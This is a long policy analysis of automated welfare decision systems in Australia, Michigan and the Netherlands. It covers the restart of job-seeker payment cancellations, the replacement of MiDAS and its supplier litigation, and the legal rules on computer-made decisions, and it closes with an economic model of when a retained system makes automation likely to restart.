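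Suspensions for missed appointments and activities also continued. There were nearly 350,000 in the first quarter of 2025, affecting more than 280,000 people, about one in three of the roughly 800,000 with requirements, according to the Antipoverty Centre's analysis of official data in *Second damning report in two weeks exposes government’s wilful negligence*. People who reconnect get the money later, but this doesn't help them pay rent due during the suspension.

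Suspensions raise a legal question much like the one about the 985 cancellations, because the law gives the secretary a choice here too. Under the October 2024 text of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024), the secretary "may" suspend a payment after a failure. The explanatory memorandum to the 2022 amendment also described flexibility not to suspend. If the software suspends someone automatically, it is unclear who has considered that choice.

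The Commonwealth Ombudsman also found that automatic suspensions in the Penalty Zone made it harder for people to challenge a penalty. The ombudsman recommended reviewing the suspensions, ideally so that people would have five days to reconnect or give a reason before their payment stopped.

### What restarted on 26 October 2026

DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, gave notice of the restart in August. Duggan (2026), in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, said the restart depended on successful system testing and other checks, and promised to resume each power only once satisfied that the software and decision-making would comply with the law. On 19 October, Duggan confirmed that two powers would return a week later. DEWR can again cancel payments when people fail to reconnect within four weeks, and suspend them when people refuse a suitable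 job or accept one but don't start.

Before the restart, DEWR removed all recorded failures for missed requirements and lifted every active suspension, so nobody could lose a payment immediately because of an old missed appointment. It also corrected the date calculation and the reconnection notices, which now explain what the person did wrong, what they have to do and by when. People have five business days to give a valid reason or re-engage before a suspension, and then four weeks from the reconnection notice. Providers have to declare that they are satisfied that someone refused work before they suspend that person's payment.

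The remaining powers are still paused. They include cancellations for persistent failures, which led to the ombudsman's investigation. The ombudsman recommended that these cancellations not resume until DEWR had corrected the errors and put lawful processes in place. The recommendation did not cover other cancellations.

This makes the restart sound smaller than it is. Cancellations for persistent failures affected fewer than 450 people a year, while those for failing to reconnect numbered more than 80,000 in a year. DEWR has therefore restored the power that produced nearly all of these cancellations. Some people in the larger group had presumably found work and stopped responding because they no longer needed the benefit, so fewer suffered hardship, but there is no good estimate of how many.

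There seem to be no published figures yet on the resumed cancellations. Figures for November would be of little use, because the first cancellations under the new timetable only became possible around the start of December. Someone who missed an appointment on Monday 26 October would have had until about 2 November to resolve it, and four weeks from a reconnection notice sent that day would end on 30 November. Suspensions for refusing work, however, could have started in early November.

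### Does a person decide the resumed cancellations?

Officers probably do not consider individual cases before payments are cancelled under the restarted penalties. DEWR describes the deadlines, notices and date calculations for these cancellations, but no step at which an officer considers the case. *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) states that the department can cancel payments "without human oversight". The 45 cancellations after the September pause were also automated and used the same power. Most likely, the computer ends a payment after four weeks unless the person has reconnected or someone has lifted the suspension. If so, the decision has again been delegated to the computer.

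The government has promised more human involvement, but mainly for the powers that are still paused. It included the commitment in its 2025–26 mid-year budget update, under a measure that also funded compensation. Duggan described it as human involvement in "key parts" of the process, with officers using discretion where the law requires it. That description doesn't specify how many officers there will be or how long they will have for each case.

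The law partly explains the difference. Under the October 2024 text, the secretary "must" cancel the payment of someone who fails to reconnect within four weeks. The change to "may" applied to cancellations for persistent failures and left this duty in place. The secretary has no choice to make at this final step, so if a computer applies the four-week rule correctly, the fault that invalidated the 985 decisions would not recur in the same form.

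But earlier in the process, the secretary can choose whether to suspend a payment at all, and can end a suspension early if that is more appropriate, which prevents the cancellation. Nobody considers either option unless someone opens the file. Australian law lets the secretary use computers to make social security decisions, but the courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion. An automatic cancellation might therefore still be open to challenge because the suspension before it was automatic.

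In practice, a person would review Leila's case mainly if she asked. She could call her provider or the contact centre, explain what happened and keep her payment. If she were in hospital or had lost her phone, she would be less likely to call, even though she would be more likely to need the review. As with MiDAS's questionnaires and Robodebt's letters, the penalty falls on people who don't respond, although the TCF notices are now clearer and the law sets out the consequence.

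Having an officer check each cancellation would take roughly 50 full-time staff if there were 80,000 cancellations a year and each check took an hour. Trying to reach people who had already missed several notices could take much longer, but the task is still far smaller than Michigan's backlog of flagged claims in 2020.

### The missing Digital Protections Framework

The 2022 amendments also required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, but set no deadline. The framework, a legal instrument to protect people who use online employment services, had to cover natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility.

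DEWR worked on a draft framework in 2022 and 2023. After the Robodebt Royal Commission reported, the secretary postponed it to keep it consistent with government-wide reforms of automated decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this understandable but inadequate, since DEWR could have issued the framework and revised it later. DEWR also argued that its procedures already included many of the protections, but those procedures had failed to detect the unlawful cancellations for 17 months.

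In September 2026 DEWR consulted the public on a new draft. It was still considering the responses a month later, when the cancellations resumed without the safeguards Parliament had asked for four and a half years earlier.

The framework might not have prevented the errors. The earlier draft would have required the secretary to take reasonable steps to ensure quality checks on automated processes, but DEWR already had checks, which failed because staff misunderstood the law they were checking against. The ombudsman nevertheless thought better-developed safeguards could have reduced the risk. A binding instrument would also have given job seekers and their lawyers a published standard to hold DEWR to.

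### The department's case and the welfare groups' objections

DEWR mainly argues that it has to administer the law Parliament passed. If the law requires cancellation after four weeks, an official cannot leave the power unused indefinitely because welfare groups dislike it. DEWR can also point to specific repairs. The date error had a clear cause, the corrected software should give people the full four weeks, and a new team will monitor the system. A person now has to miss a requirement, fail to resolve it within five business days and then fail to reconnect for another four weeks before the payment ends.

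The five groups that made the joint statement of 19 October all belonged to DEWR's own reference group on the TCF. They included ACOSS and Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres. The groups complained that the department had not satisfactorily answered their questions about the lawfulness of the system, including suspensions. They also warned that callers to its National Customer Service Line routinely waited more than three hours for help with unfair penalties. If so, the delays are a serious problem, because job seekers need to reach someone before the four weeks run out.

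Economic Justice Australia's chief executive, Kate Allingham, said in the same statement that its analysis had found about 310,000 people with illegally cancelled payments. That is roughly the total for December 2020 to September 2024 at 80,000 a year, so the figure seems to include almost everyone who lost a payment for failing to reconnect while the date error existed. They may all have a legal complaint if the computer cancelled their payments too early. But many would not have reconnected in the missing days either, so probably far fewer than 310,000 lost a payment they would otherwise have kept.

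In October 2026, DEWR began sending batches of invitations to apply for compensation to the people in this group most likely to qualify. Anyone else whose payment it cancelled under this power between December 2020 and December 2025 can also apply. DEWR is not treating everyone in the group as owed money, and an invitation does not guarantee payment.

The groups oppose all compulsory activities for people on benefits, so fixing the software would not fully satisfy them. About a million people have such requirements, according to an Antipoverty Centre figure in The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). But someone who supports the penalties could still share the concerns about unanswered phones and the missing framework. DEWR could have dealt with both before the restart without giving up any of its powers.

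### Why the restart took two years

During the pause, DEWR kept the TCF's software, providers, legal powers and a working process for suspensions. To resume cancellations for failing to reconnect, it corrected dates, rewrote notices and trained staff. A government starting from nothing would have needed to write the rules, build links to the payment system and hire providers across the country.

Even so, the cancellations stayed off for 25 months, and those for persistent failures will have been off for at least 30 if they return in early 2027, as DEWR expects. Duggan told a Senate committee that the wait was longer because it was more complex to make these powers lawful, Shepparton News reported. The condition of the old software probably contributed, since one repair had already caused wrong penalties and every later change would have needed more testing. By keeping the code, DEWR avoided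 building a new system but was left with one that was difficult to change safely.

The case is weak evidence that keeping old software leads an agency to resume automation, because DEWR always described the stop as a pause and Parliament left the penalties in force. If DEWR had deleted the code in 2024, it would still have had a legal duty to cancel the payments of people who failed to reconnect, and would have had to build new software or do the work by hand. The retained software may have had more influence on which penalties returned first. DEWR began with the cancellations that leave officers the least to decide, while those that require discretion remain paused until the government adds the human involvement it has promised.

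## Suppliers, contracts and replacement platforms

FAST Enterprises, the software company that built MiDAS, was still its supplier in November 2022, seven years after Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud findings. The agency's director ended those findings with an order, but to stop depending on FAST, the agency had to replace the software that took claims and paid benefits. It finished the replacement in November 2026.

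### Who built MiDAS

Michigan first hired CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy, to help write the tender for a new unemployment system. Around February 2010, CSG also began running the office that oversaw the project. Before choosing a company to program the system, the state used the tender to request software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

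CSG advised having an examiner review the computer's recommendations. But it also recommended income spreading, the method behind many of the false findings, when the employer did not reply and the worker gave no credible figures.

FAST signed its contract on 29 August 2011. It agreed to adapt GenTax, one of its off-the-shelf products, to Michigan's needs, train the staff and produce templates for letters and questionnaires. Clayton Tierney, the agency manager in charge of the project, testified that the agency wrote the logic trees and FAST turned them into code.

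The agency already had a policy of treating an unanswered questionnaire as fraud before it started working with FAST, as the court acknowledged in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2022). So the policy did not come from the supplier, and changing suppliers would not necessarily end it.

Cahoo's lawsuit over MiDAS originally named a third company, SAS Institute, which sells analytics software. It is unclear which of the fraud tools SAS supplied.

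### Why FAST stayed after August 2015

Tierney testified that FAST's contract covered "the universe of what's done by UI" (unemployment insurance). The contract included claims, overpayments, collections and the seizure of tax refunds. Once MiDAS was running, FAST moved to support and maintenance. Automatic fraud findings were one function of a much larger product. Ending the contract because of them would have left the agency with no one obliged to keep payments working.

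FAST's employees also worked alongside the agency's staff and used state email addresses. After years of this, they probably knew things about Michigan's version of GenTax that nobody at the agency did. When the agency chose a replacement, it expected broader control over its system and less custom coding, which suggests that it had found MiDAS hard to change without help. Its director, Julia Dale, said the old system's limitations had "hamstrung" the agency, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Taps Vendor to Overhaul Embattled UI System*.

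Most of this evidence comes from the agency itself, which had a reason to blame old software for its problems. The agency's dependence on FAST also had limits, since FAST bid against four other companies for the replacement and lost to Deloitte.

It is unclear when FAST's work for Michigan ended, or whether the 2011 contract was still in force in 2022 or had been replaced by a later one. MiWAM, the web portal, needed maintenance until it closed in November 2026, and FAST most likely provided it. It is also unclear when CSG's and SAS's contracts ended.

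Dale argued that if Michigan had started replacing MiDAS earlier, the agency might have been halfway through an upgrade when the pandemic hit. The dates partly support this. The agency issued its tender in 2022 and finished the replacement in November 2026, between four and five years later. At that pace, a tender issued in August 2015 would have produced a working system between late 2019 and mid-2020, just as claims peaked. But MiDAS itself had taken only about two years from FAST's contract to launch, and a replacement built that quickly could have been finished well before the pandemic.

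### The suppliers in court

Cahoo and four other workers sued FAST, CSG and agency officials under section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting with a state's authority. The companies answered that the agency had made all the decisions.

In December 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan allowed the case to continue because the workers' injuries were "fairly traceable" to both companies, which is an easier test to meet than the one for liability. The court also refused to let the five workers sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused, which greatly reduced how much the companies stood to lose.

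The following March the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to decide the case in the companies' favour without a trial, except on the claim of one worker, Hyon Pak, who had not suffered a constitutional injury. The judge thought a jury could find that CSG should have foreseen the false findings, given its advice on income spreading and its role in the tender.

The judge wrote that FAST had a better argument because it may have had very little control over the agency's policies. But witnesses disagreed about whether FAST employees had helped write the questionnaires and notices. When FAST also pointed out that MiDAS was not a "person" anyone could sue, the judge replied by quoting the line "MiDAS did not create itself" from an earlier appeal in the case.

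FAST also argued in its defence that it had relied in good faith on the law of the time, which it said did not forbid automatic decisions. The judge rejected this too, because Michigan law already required the agency to "designate representatives" to examine claims, and software could not be a representative. A government's instructions may therefore fail to protect a supplier that could have read the statute for itself.

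In 2022 the court confirmed that the workers could sue both companies as state actors. The companies qualified because they had worked so closely with the agency, whose managers supervised the companies' employees and approved their work. A government contract alone would not have been enough.

These rulings cleared the way for a trial but did not find either company liable. The June 2023 appeal decision, which gave two agency supervisors immunity, did not settle the companies' liability either. The caption of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) lists FAST and CSG only in a linked appeal by a woman who wanted to join the case. Private companies cannot claim that kind of immunity, though they could have used the court's finding that the workers had received some notice. It is unclear how the claims against FAST and CSG ended.

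### Replacing MiDAS

Michigan chose Deloitte to replace MiDAS in November 2022. The firm already supported unemployment systems in 15 states, and it knew the weaknesses of Michigan's system from reviewing the agency's exposure to fraud during the pandemic. The agency signed the contract on 28 April 2023, at an estimated cost of $78 million over ten years, and expected Deloitte's product, uFACTS, to be fully working within two years. Deloitte later reviewed the software behind Australia's job-seeker penalties.

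Michigan's replacement system, MiUI, took three and a half years. By late 2025 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had split the launch in two, with employers' tax functions due on 15 December and benefits in summer 2026, according to its *Employers can get an early look at UIA's upcoming computer system* (2025). The agency then missed the December date and moved the tax launch to 23 February 2026, according to SBAM's *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency Delays the Rollout of MiUI System* (2025). Benefits followed on 9 November. Between the two launches, employers had to pay their taxes in the new system and handle benefit claims in the old one.

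The final switch required closing the agency for a week. From the afternoon of 2 November, workers could not use its website, phone lines or local offices while staff moved the records, according to *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon* (Briscoe, 2026). People who had not confirmed their eligibility before the shutdown could do so afterwards, but their payments might be late. When the agency chose Deloitte, it had said that users should not experience interruptions.

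These costs help explain why an agency would keep a platform it disliked. But the $78 million overstates the cost of leaving MiDAS, because the agency would have had to pay someone to run its computers over those ten years anyway.

The new system, now live as MiUI, is almost certainly Deloitte's uFACTS, since the agency announced each as the replacement for MiWAM. Briscoe (2026), in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, reported that MiUI completely replaces the old system, so MiDAS has probably stopped processing claims. The agency could still be keeping a copy for old cases or audits, as the Dutch tax authority did with backups of its fraud register. There seems to be no public account of what happened to the code.

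Even if Michigan has deleted its copy of GenTax, some of what produced the false findings remains. GenTax is a commercial product that FAST can presumably sell to other governments. The claim histories are now in MiUI, and the agency can still give Deloitte any rules the law allows.

### What the new platform can automate

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency has promoted the new platform partly as a way to catch fraud. In its contract announcement, the agency said the system would connect to other databases to identify fraudulent claims. Dale also looked forward to dedicated workflows for fraud investigations, which the old system largely lacked. These would suit human review because they can send a flagged claim to an investigator and record what the investigator did with it. It is unclear whether MiUI also scores claims or claimants for risk, or which decisions it can make without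 staff.

The state does want more automation in general. Officials described the change to Briscoe as part of a philosophy of automating standard procedures so that staff can give more attention to complicated claims. This is sensible when nobody disputes a claim and the worker needs to be paid. The danger is that a complicated claim may be treated as standard. MiDAS could process an unanswered questionnaire easily because it only had to check whether the deadline had passed, but there were many possible reasons for not answering, and the computer could not find out which one applied.

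In MiUI's first weeks, some workers were due to receive notices that they had certified late, although the cause might have been the agency's own shutdown or its move from fortnightly to weekly certification. The agency asked them to answer any questionnaire promptly. Daily Press reported that it also promised to review each situation individually and expected to excuse most of the late certifications. MiUI therefore still follows a flag with a questionnaire, as MiDAS did, but this time the agency has promised that a person will look at the case. It also warned people about the problem in advance, which it had not done with MiDAS.

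Workers also depend more on the website now. The agency has closed its automated phone line for certifying and no longer takes new claims by phone. Under MiDAS, many people missed questionnaires because they had stopped checking their online accounts. Simpler letters and a site that works on phones should help, but some people will still miss messages posted on the site.

Deloitte's platform should also be easier to alter. It limits the custom coding needed to analyse data or change a programme, according to Route Fifty's *Updated UI system to provide faster service, fraud detection* (2022). With MiDAS, a wrong penalty calculation could go uncorrected for many months. If the agency can now fix such errors itself, claimants will benefit, but it could also add automatic decisions more easily. In this respect, replacing a platform can create more latent capacity for automated decisions than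 keeping the old one.

Since the scandal, Michigan has barred fraud findings that rest solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer, so the agency could not lawfully use that capacity to restore auto-adjudication exactly as it was. Automatic holds on payments are a more likely risk. MiDAS was already imposing them in 2020 without any fraud finding, and links to more databases could produce more conflicting information about a claim, which would create more reasons to stop a payment.

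### Contracts in Australia and the Netherlands

It is unclear whether Robodebt's private debt collectors kept their contracts after November 2019. When Services Australia resumed collection in 2021, it may have used other collectors or its own staff. It is also unclear who maintained the programme's online system.

Australia's job-seeker penalties are a closer parallel to Michigan. The employment companies, whose main job is to help people find work, kept working for the government during the pause. If the government had ended their contracts over the unlawful cancellations, job seekers would have lost that help too, even though the companies did not decide them.

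A system can also become hard to change when no outside supplier is to blame. The employment department had its own IT staff but still took years to correct known faults in the penalty software. The Dutch tax authority attributed the slow replacement of KTA, one of its high-risk systems, to its own workload.

It is unclear whether the company that built FSV, the Dutch register of fraud suspicions, still had a contract after staff lost access in 2020. Storing the backups would not require a contract with that company.

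## Laws that allow or forbid a computer to decide

An agency can let software decide cases only if the law permits it, no matter who supplies the software. Michigan allows only people to make fraud findings. The European Union generally forbids fully automated decisions with serious effects but lets its member states make exceptions. Australia lets a computer make almost any social security decision, and Robodebt did not change that.

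### Who can undo a stop

An agency can stop automating decisions by choice or because a settlement, court, regulator or statute requires it to. A different party can reverse the change in each case.

| Kind of stop | Example | Who can undo it | How quickly | How publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own choice | DEWR's July 2024 pause of cancellations for persistent failures | DEWR's secretary | Once the secretary considers the process lawful | As publicly as DEWR chooses |
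| Settlement | Michigan's 2017 promise to end income spreading | Both sides together, or a court | Probably weeks or months | At least the workers' lawyers would know |
| Court ruling | *Amato*, 2019 | A higher court, or Parliament by changing the law | Months or years | In court or Parliament |
| Regulator's order | The ban on KTA that the Dutch regulator may impose in December 2027 | The regulator, or a court on appeal | Months or years | Usually in a published decision |
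| Statute | Michigan's 2016 law on fraud findings | The legislature | Days or years, depending on its majority | In a recorded vote |

DEWR's pause, which began without an announcement, was the easiest of these to reverse. The department accepted the ombudsman's recommendation to keep the cancellations paused until the secretary was satisfied that they would be lawful, according to DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025). But the secretary still makes that judgement, and the recommendation is not binding.

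The Michigan settlement let the workers' lawyers enforce the agency's promises, but after the two years of reports ended, the lawyers would have had to find out about a breach some other way.

*Amato* did not rule out debts based on better evidence than averages. Parliament can also grant legal authority that a court has found missing, as it did in 2020 for a narrower use of averaging.

The Dutch government would find it harder to escape a regulator's ban on KTA than a court ruling based only on Dutch law, because the Dutch parliament cannot repeal EU data protection rules.

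A statute is the best protection against a quiet reversal, but only if it is specific. DEWR could leave the Digital Protections Framework unfinished for years because Parliament had set no deadline.

### Michigan's rule that a person must find fraud

Michigan law now requires a human to make any finding of fraud. Under the 2016 statute, an employee or agent of the Unemployment Insurance Agency must examine the facts and independently decide that the violation was intentional, and cannot rely only on a discrepancy identified by a computer.

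A worker's lawyer can use the word "independently" to challenge a finding. If the records showed an employee approving findings seconds apart, the lawyer could argue that nobody had examined the facts. Without such evidence, it would be hard to tell a real examination from a quick sign-off.

Under the statute, the computer can still flag claims, calculate penalties and hold payments, as it did in 2020.

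An agency director could not bring back auto-adjudication alone. Michigan would have to repeal this rule and probably also persuade the U.S. Department of Labor, which objected to automated fraud findings in 2015.

### The European rule and the Dutch exception

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly serious way. An organisation can still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.

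The Dutch act that implements the GDPR uses the last of these exceptions. Its Article 40 permits automated decisions that are necessary to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public task, unless they are based on profiling. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their behaviour or reliability.

Toeslagen can therefore let a computer calculate a rent allowance from an applicant's rent, income and household. It could not use this exception to refuse the allowance automatically based on a model's prediction that the application contained an error.

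The old risk model profiled applicants, but an official then decided each case, so Article 22 appeared not to apply. In December 2023, however, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the article more broadly. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Toeslagen's officials never saw the risk score, so they could hardly have relied on it in the same way. But Toeslagen withheld payment on new applications while staff checked them. Being selected could be as serious as a refusal for a family waiting months for childcare money, and no official had decided that the family should wait. A court might therefore reasonably treat the selection as a decision.

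The Dutch tax authority also faces limits beyond Article 22. The regulator objected to the FSV register partly because no law was precise enough to permit it. Parliament could fix that kind of defect by specifying which data the tax authority may combine, how it may use them to select cases and when it must delete them. A narrow law could restrain the authority, but a broad one could legalise much of what it already does. Either law would have to comply with the GDPR and could not excuse discrimination.

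### Section 6A: a computer's decision counts as the secretary's

Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act lets the secretary, the official who heads the department, arrange to use computer programs for any purpose for which the secretary may make social security decisions. The programs must be "under the Secretary's control", and a decision that a program makes counts as the secretary's own.

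If a computer cancels Leila's benefit, the law treats the decision as the secretary's. Leila cannot overturn it merely because no person was involved. But the decision needs the same facts and legal grounds as one made by a person.

Section 6A could not make Robodebt lawful because averaged tax data did not prove a debt, whether a computer or an officer relied on it. For the same reason, the government could stop averaging without amending the section.

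According to the Federal Register of Legislation, section 6A was in the Act in August 2019, three months before the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income. The Commonwealth Ombudsman described it as current law six years later, in the first report on the job-seeker penalties. Services Australia's *Social Security Guide*, a reference for staff, also cites it. The Act was still in force in September 2026, and there is no sign that Parliament had repealed the section.

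Australia ended Robodebt but kept its general legal permission for automated welfare decisions. An agency planning a new scheme would not have to ask Parliament for that permission again, although it might need other powers.

One good reason to keep such a permission is that much of what a benefits computer does is routine. In 2019 the same Act also had separate sections on using computers to change and transfer payments. Repealing section 6A because of Robodebt could have slowed ordinary payments or raised doubts about whether they were valid, which is another reason to keep it.

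Parliament could instead add safeguards to section 6A. Section 101B in AustLII's *National Health Act 1953* (1953), a newer provision for medicines and other health programmes, also lets computers act for officials, but it allows the official to replace a computer's incorrect decision. Section 6A contains no such power, though other parts of the social security law let the secretary review decisions.

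The requirement of control could also matter more than it has so far. The job-seeker software was arguably no longer under the secretary's control when it cancelled 45 payments despite a pause. If so, section 6A would not cover those decisions.

### Why a discretion is hard to automate

When the law says the secretary "must" cancel a payment after four weeks without contact, a computer can check the date and whether the person has reconnected. Changing "must" to "may" means someone also has to consider whether cancellation is right for that person. Parliament made this change for persistent failures in 2022 but did not list what an officer should take into account, which the ombudsman thought left the discretion very broad.

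Suppose Leila misses a morning appointment but turns up that afternoon. A programmer could write a rule to spare anyone who attends on the same day, but it would not help a job seeker who arrives the next morning because a flood had closed the road. More rules would cover more cases, but the computer could still consider only the facts that somebody had thought to record. Australian courts also expect an official with discretion to be willing to depart from a general policy when the case calls for it, which a fixed program cannot do.

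A defender of automation could reply that section 6A covers "any purposes" for which the secretary may decide and does not exclude discretions. They could add that officers also follow written guidelines, and that two officers may treat the same excuse differently. The courts have not settled the question. The ombudsman's guide advises agencies not to automate a discretion until they have independent external legal advice.

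A safer design would let the computer use discretion only in the person's favour, for instance by not penalising anyone who attends on the same day. An officer would decide the remaining cases and could choose a milder response on the screen. In its guide, the ombudsman also tells agencies to make sure their systems do not constrain officials' discretion, a test the penalty software failed.

Parliament could also remove the legal problem by changing "may" back to "must". The computer could then cancel lawfully, but nobody would have the power to spare Leila at that stage. A government that wants to automate more therefore has a reason to write stricter laws with fewer exceptions. That could leave people worse off than if a computer exercised the discretion imperfectly.

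### Australian reform since the Royal Commission

In July 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit automated systems for fairness, bias and ease of use. Under the framework, people would have a clear way to seek review. Departments would explain their automated decisions in plain language and make the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

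The government accepted both recommendations later that year, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. They were only to "consider" these reforms, so accepting them committed the government to very little. At the time, the closest thing to a national framework was eight voluntary AI ethics principles.

The Australian Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on automated decision-making reform between November 2024 and January 2025. It was still considering a framework when it published its summary in August 2025 (*Automated Decision-Making Reform*).

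In July 2026, the Australian government put the Attorney-General in charge of regulating automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. It had ordered work on a federal framework covering decisions by government agencies, wrote the pseudonymous Darth Sahara (2026) in *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* ("Australia has begun regulating 'digital officials'"). Carolino (2026), in *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*, published that week, also includes the framework among the government's AI safety considerations. Three years after the Royal Commission reported, the government had decided to prepare rules, but that decision did not yet bind any agency.

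Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. According to *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026), Chaney complained that the government had accepted the Royal Commission's two recommendations but had not carried them out. Wright adds that the government had not committed to any safeguards. That seems too strong after the July announcement, but Chaney was right that no general framework was in force.

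Chaney's bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, according to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Agencies would also have to:

- assess the risks before automating an action
- notify the people affected and explain the decision
- let staff override high-risk systems
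- list their systems in a public register

The ombudsman would gain powers to review and audit the systems.

The bill would regulate automation that other laws already permit, so section 6A would remain. The bill might not stop DEWR from automatically cancelling payments after four weeks, because the secretary has no choice under the law at that step. But DEWR would have to explain the decision, and if the system counted as high-risk, an officer would need to be able to override it. Job seekers and their lawyers had to work out from official statements which penalties a computer was deciding, and the register could have shown them.

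In the speech introducing the bill, Chaney argued that computers can process routine decisions faster and more consistently, leaving staff more time for complex cases. The bill is unlikely to pass without the government's support. OPAX lists five other bills from Chaney since 2023, and Parliament has dropped four of them from its list of pending business. The bill may still influence the government's own framework, because it sets out specific duties that a draft can be compared with.

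### Aged-care assessments that staff could not override

Chaney's main example was Support at Home, a programme that pays for care for older Australians living at home. For most of the year before Chaney's speech, an automated tool had determined how much support each person received. Staff could not change a result even when they believed it was wrong.

Chaney told Parliament that some older people had lost much of their support even though their condition was getting worse, and that experienced people considered some of the results clearly wrong. The complaints show that the tool had no adequate way to correct a suspected mistake, but there is no reliable figure for how many mistakes it made.

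Michigan's fraud investigators made the final finding after 2015, but aged-care staff had to accept the computer's result even if they knew an applicant's circumstances.

One advantage of a tool without an override is that it treats people with the same recorded needs alike. Staff might otherwise be more generous to applicants who argue well or have a relative to help them. But an agency could allow overrides, require a written reason for each, and check whether some offices used them far more than others. This would keep much of the consistency and show where the tool was failing.

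Patricia Sparrow, head of the older people's organisation COTA Australia, wanted people to have access to someone with the authority to review and change a decision. According to Wright, she also expected the outcome of a review to remove the risk that older people had been carrying.

### The 2026 disability support law

The second dispute concerned the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. In 2023 critics were already calling its automated assessments "Roboplanning". Bill Shorten, the minister at the time, rejected the comparison with Robodebt because people remained involved in the assessments and could change the resulting plans.

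By September 2026, Chaney was warning that the government was introducing automated tools to decide who was eligible and then how much support they received. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that the Senate had passed an NDIS Amendment Bill on 18 August by 28 votes to 12. The House of Representatives passed it the next day, and it became law on 20 August. A parliament can therefore complete the last steps towards a new legal power within days, even if the preparation took much longer.

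Weisenberger, a strong critic of the NDIS law, wrote that it gives a computer program the power to make decisions, removes a right of appeal and takes 240,000 people off the scheme. Weisenberger also mentioned denials about automation. If this description of the computer power is correct, Parliament has allowed automated NDIS decisions, but the scheme's managers can still choose how far to use them. Section 6A has likewise allowed computers to make almost any social security decision, but officers still make many of them.

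Losing the right to appeal could matter more than the use of a computer, because an automated decision that someone can readily challenge may do less damage than a human decision that nobody can overturn. The Australian Federation of Disability Organisations was worried about standardised assessments as well as automation. It wanted people to be able to understand and challenge decisions, and it wanted humans always to oversee them.

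Weisenberger also criticised the 36 senators who did not vote. But Australian senators on opposing sides often agree to miss a vote in pairs, so the absent senators may have had a position, and their votes might not have changed the result.

There is no sign that either the aged care or the disability support programme uses the software behind Robodebt or the job-seeker penalties. The government introduced a new tool for aged care and had a new law passed for disability support, so its interest in automated decisions did not depend on keeping the old platforms.

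## Whether retained systems make a return to automation more likely

A government can automate decisions without an old platform, as Australia did in aged care, but keeping one may make a return to automation more likely. Suppose two agencies have both stopped automated decisions and differ only in that one kept its software, data and contracts while the other got rid of them. On this hypothesis, the first agency is more likely to automate again because restarting costs it less. It might even do so when the savings would not have justified building a new system.

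The hypothesis would be wrong if agencies that dismantled their systems automated again as often as agencies that kept them. Keeping a system would make little difference if the savings from automation were nearly always large enough to pay for new software, or too small to justify even restarting the old system.

### Dixit's model of entry and exit

Economists have studied a similar problem in firms. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, considered a firm that can enter or leave a market while the price of its product follows a random walk, so nobody can predict the next change. The firm cannot recover the cost of entering or leaving.

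In a simple example, a firm expects today's price to last forever. Making one unit a year costs $100, entering the market costs $400, leaving it costs $100, and the interest rate is 5%. An idle firm would enter if the price were above $120, which covers the running cost and $20 a year in interest on the entry cost. An active firm would stay until the price fell below $95. At $96 it loses $4 a year, which is less than the $5 in interest on the cost of leaving. Between $95 and $120, an active firm stays in and an idle firm stays out, although both face the same market, an effect called hysteresis.

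Dixit found that uncertainty about the price widens the gap. The firm in the example would enter only at some price above $120 and leave only at some price below $95. An idle firm has reason to wait because the price might drop soon after it pays to enter. An active firm has reason to put up with losses because the price might recover, and coming back would mean paying the entry cost again. In Dixit's numerical solutions, hysteresis was significant even when the unrecoverable costs were small.

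*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a working paper on the same problem, covers a broader range of assumptions about how conditions change. It shows that the gap tends to widen as unrecoverable costs grow, but that the effect of greater volatility depends on the process producing it.

A benefits agency that stops automated decisions but keeps the system is like a firm outside the market that has already paid most of the cost of entry. Keeping the system makes it easier to restart, but also easier to stop, because officials can pause it without scrapping it. Australia's employment department took almost ten months to pause its first job-seeker penalties, and it might have taken longer if a pause had meant scrapping the software. Retained systems could therefore lead to both more restarts and earlier stops, and the model alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

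### When a restart pays: an invented agency

A hypothetical agency handles 20,000 cases a year and plans five years ahead, so its plan covers 100,000 cases. It expects automated decisions to cause $5 million in legal losses over the five years. Restarting its old system would cost $2 million, and building a new one would cost $60 million.

Restarting the retained system makes financial sense only if automation saves more than $7 million (the restart cost plus the legal losses), or $70 a case. If the agency had dismantled the system, the savings would have to exceed $65 million, or $650 a case.

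| Saving per case | Agency that kept its system | Agency that dismantled it |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | Staff keep deciding | Staff keep deciding |
| $200 | Restarts | Staff keep deciding |
| $700 | Restarts | Builds a new system |

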